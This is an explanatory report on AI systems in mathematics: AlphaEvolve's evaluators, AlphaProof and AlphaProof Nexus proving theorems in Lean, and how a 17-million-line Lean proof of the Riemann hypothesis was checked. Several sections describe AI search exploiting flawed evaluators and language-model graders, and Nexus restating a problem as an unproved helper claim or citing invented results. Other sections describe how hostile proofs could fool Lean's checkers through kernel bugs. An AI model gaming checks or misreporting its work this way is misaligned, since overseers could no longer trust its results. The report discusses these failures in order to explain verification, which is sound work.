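Such an evaluator is easy to fool. The function sin²(100πx) is zero at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and every other multiple of 0.01, so a program that samples only those points will calculate the area under it as zero. The true area between 0 and 1 is one half. Since the score divides by an area, a function whose area the evaluator underestimates can get an enormous score.

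The exploit was noticed because it produced impossible scores. A smaller error would have been harder to spot, since a false score of 0.40 would have looked like a new record.

The team fixed this by allowing only step functions, which are flat on intervals of a fixed width. As the copy slides from one step to the next, the area under the product changes linearly. The area is therefore smallest when the copy has moved a whole number of steps, and a program can calculate that minimum exactly with a finite sum. The team never returned to the first problem, but this approach, combined with search mode, improved the previous bounds on all the related problems they tried.

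Evaluators can also miss violations of a condition that has to hold everywhere. Some problems need a function that is never negative beyond a certain point, and an evaluator that samples the function can miss a dip. For example, (x − 0.505)² − 0.00001 is positive at every multiple of 0.01 but negative between about 0.502 and 0.508. In one such problem, AlphaEvolve chose the points where the function touches zero without crossing it, and a tiny rounding error there can create a crossing or hide one. The team wrote two evaluators for this problem. One was fast but what the team called "leaky", because it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about 16 digits. The other was slower and used exact fractions. For a related bound on how densely spheres can fill space, the team had to use extra precision and exact fractions.

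The search also exploited evaluators that queried cheap, unreliable language models. This is a concern because AlphaEvolve users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with a program, such as the simplicity of code.

A loose evaluator does much less harm when a rigorous check follows it. For the 593 spheres, the evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, and the search tried to bring the sum to zero. With rounded numbers, it could only reduce the sum to below about 10⁻²⁰, so the team used a mathematical result to show that an arrangement this close to perfect can be turned into an exact one. In other cases the second check was only a better measurement. The researchers sampled the final polynomials at more points for one problem, and estimated the areas of overlapping triangles again with separate code for another.

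The score that works best for the search often measures something other than what people want to claim. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score counts how many touch, but the search went faster and further with a score based on the distances between them, because that score also reflected small improvements. Someone still has to confirm that the cylinders touch.

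The same trade-off appears in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three open problems where the evaluator could only measure performance on test cases. Bérczi found that without a graded score, the search tended either to stall or to exploit loopholes. He ran about ten experiments per problem, each lasting between a few hours and two days, and closed loopholes and improved the tests between experiments.

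Renumbering the points of a network doesn't change the network, but a program can do well on a test set by relying on the particular numbering. As one of his precautions, Bérczi renumbered the points at random several times and scored each program on its worst result, or close to it. He calls the evaluator "immutable mathematics", since changing it changes what the experiment means. AI tools helped write his evaluators, so a language model contributed to the part of the system that is supposed to catch a language model's errors. He offers his results as conjectures and algorithms and does not claim to have proved anything.

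Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running it. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and working out how to score solutions so that AlphaEvolve would reach valid ones.

### Data centres, chips and training code

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, where the evaluator was usually a simulation or a speed test. Google's Borg program assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while most of its processor is idle, that idle capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a short rule that scores each machine, and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take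 and m is the share of its free memory. A machine scores −2.2 if the job would take 10 per cent of both, and −4.75 if it would take 10 per cent of the free processor capacity and 40 per cent of the free memory. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would take similar shares of free processor capacity and free memory.

During the search, a simulator scored each rule on past records of Google's workloads. Google then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used and deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment show that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Bin-packing rules from FunSearch did badly on unfamiliar mixes of items, but this rule only has to suit Google's own jobs, and the company can keep measuring whether it does. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not send a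 job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg removes those machines before the rule ranks the rest.

Google used a similar safeguard in the code that trains its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve could change only how the program divides a large matrix multiplication into pieces, so it could affect the speed but not the answer. The evaluator timed each version on real chips. Google kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search to test the result. It reports an average speed-up of 23 per cent for the multiplication, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

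Two other projects lacked that safeguard. AlphaEvolve edited low-level code for attention, a central operation in language models, and made it 32 per cent faster. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers verified the change. Other design tools found the same simplification later in the process, so the chip would probably have included it anyway.

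All of these figures come from Google. Anyone can recheck the 48 terms, but nobody outside the company can repeat its data centre measurements.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December. According to *CodeEvolve* (2025), the open-source system it describes, built outside Google, has matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

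In May 2026 Google DeepMind published a list of newer results, most of them measurements. The company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips. A change to its Spanner database cut the extra data the system writes by 20 per cent. On a problem about running electricity grids, AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found workable solutions from 14 per cent to more than 88 per cent. FM Logistic, a customer, reported routes 10.4 per cent more efficient than its previous ones, which would save more than 15,000 kilometres a year. The list also includes mathematics, such as better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which usually rest on an explicit network that a program can check.

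Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work with encrypted data without decrypting it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which a program can return to the pool only if it is correct and highly ranked. Google DeepMind's list for 2026 includes "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models", but the company does not describe them or explain how it scored them.

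## How do AlphaProof and its successors produce proofs that Lean accepts?

AlphaEvolve needs a new evaluator for almost every problem, and its search will exploit a badly written one. A system that searches for proofs can train on millions of different problems because the same proof checker gives it feedback on all of them.

### A two-line proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean. It claims that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

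```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces P and Q as arbitrary statements, and gives the claim. The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and the word "by" opens the proof. The step `intro h` assumes P ∧ Q and calls this assumption h, which leaves Q ∧ P to prove. The step `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` then proves Q with h.2, the second half of h, and P with h.1, the first half. In the other order, Lean would stop with an error, because the first position requires a proof of Q and h.1 proves P.

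Lean users call such steps tactics. Each tactic is a small program that builds part of an object called the proof term, and the kernel checks only the finished term. For this theorem, the term is a function that takes a proof of P ∧ Q and returns its two halves in reverse order. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as an ordinary compiler checks that a function declared to return a number doesn't return text.

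*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tactics don't have to be trustworthy, because acceptance depends on the kernel. When Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, they took advantage of this by compiling several common tactics to C code, which made some of them six times faster. A bug in a compiled tactic might produce a faulty proof term, but the kernel would reject it.

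A Lean file can compile without proving the theorem it states. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't found yet, and it lets them add axioms, so somebody could add the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one step. AlphaProof uses temporary axioms during its search. One of them turns a disproof of a statement into a proof of it, which is contradictory but lets the search look for disproofs the same way it looks for proofs. A separate run of the standard Lean program therefore checks every finished proof, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

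Some of AlphaProof's proofs are nearly as short as the one above. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, takes four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in a supplement, has two steps. The first uses a theorem from Mathlib about weighted averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second finishes the proof by calling a tactic that looks for a combination of known inequalities, with the expansions of four cubes, such as (a − b)³, given as hints. Longer proofs in the supplement are very hard to read, and several use "and" as the name of a variable.

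### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof combines a neural network with a search method adapted from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go. The network reads the current goal and the available assumptions, suggests six tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs all six, and the search discards any that cause errors. Each of the others leads to a new position, where the network can suggest more tactics. The search concentrates on branches with the fewest estimated steps remaining, but it also tries branches it has explored less. It stops when it has a complete proof or reaches its limit.

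The reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. For example, if the parts need three and five more tactics, the score is −6, with −1 for the split and −5 for the longer part. Adding both parts would give −9. Hubert and colleagues chose to count only the longest part because this encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

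The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. To improve further by trial and error, it needed a huge supply of problems, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate ordinary problems into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. To get more examples, they ran the translator on problems that already had a correct Lean version and kept a new translation only if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to the correct one.

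The translator turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof then used about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's AI chips trying to settle them. It tried to prove the statement in half of its attempts and to disprove it in the other half. The network trained only on steps from successful attempts.

### Why bad translations did little harm

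Many of the 80 million statements were mistranslations. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator was correct 60 per cent of the time overall, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

Translation errors matter much less than one might expect, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Suppose the original problem says that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the translator writes that it is odd. AlphaProof can disprove the translation with 1 + 1 = 2, and Lean will accept the disproof. The network then trains on correct reasoning about a statement that nobody meant to write. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, so a translation error doesn't make the feedback wrong.

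Bad translations can still waste computation, but the program that assigned problems limited this waste. It never retried a statement once AlphaProof had disproved it. It gave very little weight to statements that AlphaProof had proved 12 times in a row, and the most weight to those that AlphaProof solved in only some attempts.

The situation is quite different when people want the answer to a particular question. A proof of a mistranslated statement leaves the original question open, even though the kernel has accepted the proof. A translator that fails 40 per cent of the time is good enough to produce training material but can't be trusted with the statement of the problem itself. (Wrong formal statements have caused trouble well beyond AlphaProof.)

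### Extra training on a single problem

When a problem is hard, AlphaProof continues training after seeing it. Gemini writes simpler or more general versions of the problem, proposes intermediate results that might help, and varies the assumptions. The most promising variants serve as starting points for new ones, and after up to 15 rounds there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original, using the same loop of proof attempts and Lean checks, until it proves the original or runs out of time.

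Hubert and colleagues measured how much the extra computing helped on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem, on one AI chip | IMO problems proved | Putnam problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
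| 500 days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses a thousand times as much computing as the second and gains about 15 percentage points on each set. Even with that much computing, AlphaProof proved only 20.3 per cent of the IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6 per cent in algebra and 75.7 per cent in number theory.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's IMO, freezing its settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. They had asked the judges about this beforehand, and the judges cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not translate them. Problem 5 was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts hadn't managed it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on problems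 1, 2 and 6.

Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. For each of these problems, a Gemini model suggested 500 possible answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. The answer "all whole numbers" fails on problem 1 because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer is the even whole numbers. AlphaProof refuted 99 per cent of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98 per cent for problem 2, but only 7 per cent for problem 6. Gemini only had to include the right answer in its list, which is far easier than identifying it.

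AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of extra training for each, but failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. Only five contestants had solved problem 6. Mathlib had too little school geometry for Lean to express many Olympiad geometry problems, so the team gave problem 4 to AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, which solved it within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

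The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs under the contest's rules and gave all four full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind, 58 of the 609 contestants won gold. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, so the result is comparable to a silver medallist's in marks but not in time.

A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in ordinary English. These proofs needed no translation into Lean, but people had to grade them. Formal systems also improved quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists a Lean system called Aristotle that reached gold-medal level at the same Olympiad, and two others that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest.

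### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

Contest problems always have a solution that a student can find in a few hours. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system used on questions with no known answer.

In Nexus, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes and edits the Lean proof. The user supplies a file with the statement and a `sorry` where the proof should go, and marks the parts the model may change. After each edit, Lean compiles the file and returns any errors to the model. If the proof is still incomplete at the end of a session, the model writes a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. The most elaborate version of Nexus can also ask AlphaProof to prove individual steps, and it keeps a shared pool of partial proofs,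 much as AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs. At the end, another program checks that the original statement is unchanged and that the proof introduces no new axioms.

The team ran this version on 353 open problems that Paul Erdős and his collaborators had posed and that other people had already translated into Lean. It proved nine, which come from seven numbered problems because two of those contributed two parts each. One of the nine is a generalization that Erdős himself never posed. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original question.

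One such proof concerns Problem 125, a question from 1996 about two sets of numbers. The first set contains all sums of distinct powers of 3, such as 1 + 9 = 10, and the second contains all sums of distinct powers of 4, such as 4 + 16 = 20. The question is whether adding every number in the first set to every number in the second gives a set that contains at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets.

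Because 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together, the set contains no number from 207 to 242. Sums that use only smaller powers are at most (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) + (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 206, and all other sums are at least 243. Powers of 3 and 4 nearly coincide again and again at larger scales. The proof that Nexus found uses these near-coincidences in an argument by induction to show that the set's share comes as close to zero as you like for suitable values of N, so the answer to the question is no.

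In the session that Tsoukalas and colleagues print, the language model guessed this answer and divided the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the fourth, which contained the main idea. The model then broke that part into smaller claims, and AlphaProof proved the rest.

The team also had Gemini translate 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences, into Lean. To catch bad translations, Nexus first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved.

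Users can also leave part of the statement open. For one optimization problem, Nexus chose an algorithm's step sizes while looking for a proof that the algorithm converges quickly. It found a new schedule and proved a better guarantee than the one known before.

Each Erdős problem that Nexus solved cost a few hundred dollars, but this figure leaves out the failed searches. At $300 each, all 353 searches would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine proofs. The real total was probably higher, since an unsuccessful search could run for up to 3,000 sessions. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were within reach itself took significant computation.

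### How much of this was due to Lean?

After the main run, the team tried three simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems. The simplest had only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean, and many independent copies of it ran the loop of edits and error messages. The second could also call AlphaProof, and the third had the shared pool but not AlphaProof.

The simplest agent proved all nine problems. Compared with that agent, the full system cost a half to a fifth as much on two of the harder problems, including problem 125, but about twice as much on most of the others. This surprised the team, who had chosen the more elaborate system because simple loops did poorly on contest problems when they were planning the project.

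The team chose the nine problems because the full system had solved them, then gave the simple agent 100 attempts at each, so the test doesn't show that the simple agent would have found the same nine proofs among the 353 problems. But it does suggest that AlphaProof's specialized training, which took so much computation in 2024, had become optional two years later. AlphaProof on its own, with search but no extra training on variants, proved none of the nine.

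Lean's feedback did not make up for a weaker model. Two smaller Gemini models in the same loop also proved none of the nine. Since all four agents used Lean, the experiment doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done without the error messages. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the simple agent's success to both better language models and Lean's feedback.

The team's study of failed attempts gives the best evidence of what Lean contributes. Nexus often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved helper claim that restated the original in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other attempts, the model left a step unproved and described it as an established result from the literature, but people who checked found that these results were invented. A reader could easily miss either gap in an English proof, but in Lean each one leaves a visible `sorry`, so the proof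 doesn't count as finished.

Lean either accepts or rejects a whole proof, so its result is a poor guide to which unfinished proof is closest to working. The agents with a shared pool therefore used a cheaper Gemini model to rank partial proofs by clarity, plausibility and novelty. Language models are unreliable judges, and AlphaEvolve's search learned to exploit them. Here a bad ranking can misdirect the search and waste money, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof.

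Partial proofs were also useful to the mathematicians who worked with Nexus. Lean had already checked the rest of the argument, so they could concentrate on the steps still marked `sorry`.

### Correct proofs of known results

Lean's kernel can accept a proof of a result that is already known. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which Aristotle formalized in Lean. One of them, problem 397, was listed as open, but Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that it had appeared on the 2012 test that China used to select its Olympiad team.

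No bug in Lean caused this, and no improvement to the kernel would prevent it, because the kernel checks only whether a statement follows from the axioms. Whether the statement is new depends on everything people have published, including old contest papers in other languages. Checking for novelty takes a literature search, which can miss things, and the evaluators that confirmed AlphaEvolve's matrix method couldn't do that check either. The problem also looked open because it was in Erdős's catalogue.

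Other problems on the list really were open but had attracted little effort. Liu gives problem 728 as an example and says mathematicians generally regard these early successes as low-hanging fruit. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so the number of Erdős problems a system has solved is a poor measure of its contribution to mathematics.

Credit can also be in doubt when the result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. According to Liu, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A formal proof shows which library theorems it uses but not where its ideas came from.

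### Proof search at the end of 2026

Nexus still cannot solve most Erdős problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues say that problems requiring extensive new theory are even harder for it. Its successes are concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often break into manageable steps. Its results also vary a lot from one run to the next. Hubert and colleagues had described a similar limit for AlphaProof, which worked with a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. They also thought that most university groups probably could not train a system on AlphaProof's scale.

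The second obstacle has shrunk because researchers no longer need to train their own prover. Aarhus University, where Nexus co-author Gergely Bérczi works, describes the strongest current systems, both formal and informal, as software built around general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

Some researchers now find a proof in English first, then have a machine translate it into Lean. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which reasons in English, solved Erdős problem 1051 on its own. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that later turned the resulting paper into 8,513 lines of Lean. From that paper and a second one, the system formalized seven theorems covering four Erdős problems, with no `sorry` in any of them. A separate file gave the target statements, so the system didn't have to work them out from the papers.

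The proofs have also become much longer. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is reportedly about 17 million lines long. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof about the original Navier–Stokes equations, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. Part of the proof is a numerical calculation that they have not released, and nobody had independently checked the proof when Liu wrote.

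## How was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked that nobody had read in full?

On the morning of Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it in about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. By Saturday the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative had certified the proof as correct. Nobody had read the whole proof, and Alpöge did not yet understand all of it.

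The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, its value is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and Riemann extended it to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that the real part of s is ½ at all the other zeros.

The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula that goes back to Gauss estimates 78,627 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this kind of estimate stays below a bound, which is about 550 at one million. His bound also covers numbers too large for anyone ever to count the primes below them.

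Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report on the verification. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the strategy in Alpöge's note. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He said he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt.

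### The checks

Lean's developers recommend stricter checks for a malicious proof than for an honest one. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, they define malicious code as code written to trick the user or exploit bugs, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category. Alpöge's files therefore needed the stricter checks, even if people trusted him.

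The first step was to compile every file, which catches ordinary mistakes such as a step that doesn't follow or a missing case. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished shortly before noon on Friday, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University finished a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that day.

Compiling a Lean file is a poor way to check it if the file may be hostile, because its tactics run during compilation and can do almost anything on the computer. A tactic could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending a proof to the kernel. To prevent this, checkers can export the finished proof terms as plain data that cannot run, then replay them through the kernel in a clean process. The Lean and Mathlib organizations used such an "inert export", according to their joint statement, quoted in Mint (2026).

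A replay through the same kernel would repeat any bug in it, so Sutherland next ran checkers that other people had written. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 modules. Five modules hit a limit on the number of computation steps at first, and passed when he raised it.

Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented an earlier version of that third program as the first complete alternative to the official Lean 4 kernel, which is written in C++. He wrote it in Lean, and it ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. People can also use Lean to prove facts about programs written in it, including checkers. According to the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron, another checker used that weekend, both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

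Sutherland then checked the axioms, using a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes equivalent statements equal, one allows a choice of an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object. An unfinished step appears in the list as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`, even if the `sorry` is thousands of files away. Lean's editor is less strict and marks a finished theorem as successful even when it depends on an unfinished one. The list would also have included the Riemann hypothesis if the proof had assumed it as an axiom. Sutherland found only the three standard axioms.

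The same list shows whether a proof relies on compiled code. The kernel does calculations slowly, by applying rules of logic, so Lean lets an author run a compiled program instead and adopt the answer as an axiom. Lean also lets a programmer attach a fast substitute to a function, and no program checks that the two agree. Suppose a function returns 0 by definition and its substitute returns 1. The kernel can prove that the value is 0, the compiled program supplies an axiom that it is 1, and together these prove 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. The independent checkers can't catch the error because they have no access to Lean's compiler and can't repeat the calculation.

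### Did it prove the right statement?

The following file would pass every check so far. It has no unfinished steps and uses no axioms.

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

The first line gives the name "RiemannHypothesis" to a statement that is trivially true, and the second proves it. A reader would notice this in a file of two lines, but somebody could hide a change to the meaning of a symbol in 17 million lines.

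A tool called Comparator guards against this. A trusted person writes a short file with the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it. It checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

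A trusted formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll had added it to Mathlib, along with the zeta function, as they described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s other than 1, then s is either a negative even number or has real part ½. They published it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument, although this alone doesn't show that it was written correctly.

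Sutherland confirmed that Alpöge's theorem used Mathlib's definition. He also used con-leche's comparison function to match five target statements, some of them about the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions. He then checked whether he could use the result to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Those proofs should have failed if the formal version had been accidentally weaker than the real hypothesis.

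Comparator has a loophole, which its developers illustrate with the Riemann hypothesis. A challenge can leave a blank for the solver to fill in, for example with "true" or "false". If the challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its developers want a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge contains a blank. Alpöge's theorem had a fixed statement, so the problem did not arise.

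On the first day, Hindustan Times said that checking the stated theorem and the assumptions could take weeks. The joint statement on Saturday expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It certified the classical hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### False proofs that got past the kernel

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted an invalid proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof relied on a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement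 that is never true. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of his report, in an account excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug worked even against Comparator. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one at the time, and Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both. Two independent checkers therefore accepted the same false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers the worry about computers checking each other's work by arguing that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. That argument holds for accidents but is much weaker against someone looking for bugs in both.

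Patrick Hulin had found another bug earlier in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that Comparator already blocked it. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models and reported them. One overflowed a 32-bit counter in Lean's memory management, which took at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Nanoda also accepted the false proof from another.

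All three September bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. An AI system that searches for anything Lean will accept is more likely to find such a bug. AlphaEvolve's search found functions that broke its evaluator's numerical integration, and a prover that gets credit for passing the kernel would similarly be rewarded for finding a flaw in it. The usual defence is to make the final check stricter than the feedback during the search. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model works on a proof until an outside validator accepts it as a proof of the original statement. The longest proof accepted this way had 7,124 lines, and Alpöge's is more than 2,000 times as long.

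By the time Alpöge released his proof, Lean's developers had fixed these bugs and added more checks to the kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena now lists 36 versions of checkers, written in languages that include COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. At the latest count, it tests them on 97 invalid proofs, and several checkers still accept at least one. The official kernel rejects all 97. Con-leche rejects 94 and gives no verdict on the other three.

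To get a false proof certified that weekend, somebody would have had to find flaws in all of these checkers at once, including two that have themselves been proved correct. That is possible in principle but very hard to believe. The check still relies on Comparator and its sandbox, the computers, the formal statement and Lean's logic. No correctness proof can entirely remove the need to trust Lean's logic, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. But Lean's logic is about as strong as the set theory that most mathematicians already rely on, so a contradiction in it would be a problem for far more than this one theorem.

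### Where acceptance stands

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Datta reports that one team compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct. Reading those lines at one per second would take about 21 hours, and following the argument would take far longer.

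The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the result "an announcement of historic significance" but said the prize rules dated from before AI. In early December, The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quoted him as saying conversations were still going on. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the existing rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Under those rules, a paper published this month could not win before December 2028.

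A rival proof shows how unusual the one-day certification was. On the same Friday, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, uploaded a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis without any use of AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been studying it closely for months and thought it looked good so far. Many other number theorists are reserving judgement, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. People can read Masullo's proof, unlike Alpöge's, but they can't yet be as sure that it is right.

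### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that a proof by Lean code reduces mathematics to moving symbols around by the rules. He said the purpose of mathematics, like that of all science, is to ask why, "and this doesn't answer it at all". He also found "nonsensical statements" in the four-page note.

The nonsense in the note doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, because the checkers never received the note. His main point is stronger, and other mathematicians share it. James Maynard of Oxford said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. Eugenia Cheng went further and said the proof was not mathematics at all. She compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great feat of engineering that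 has nothing to do with mountaineering.

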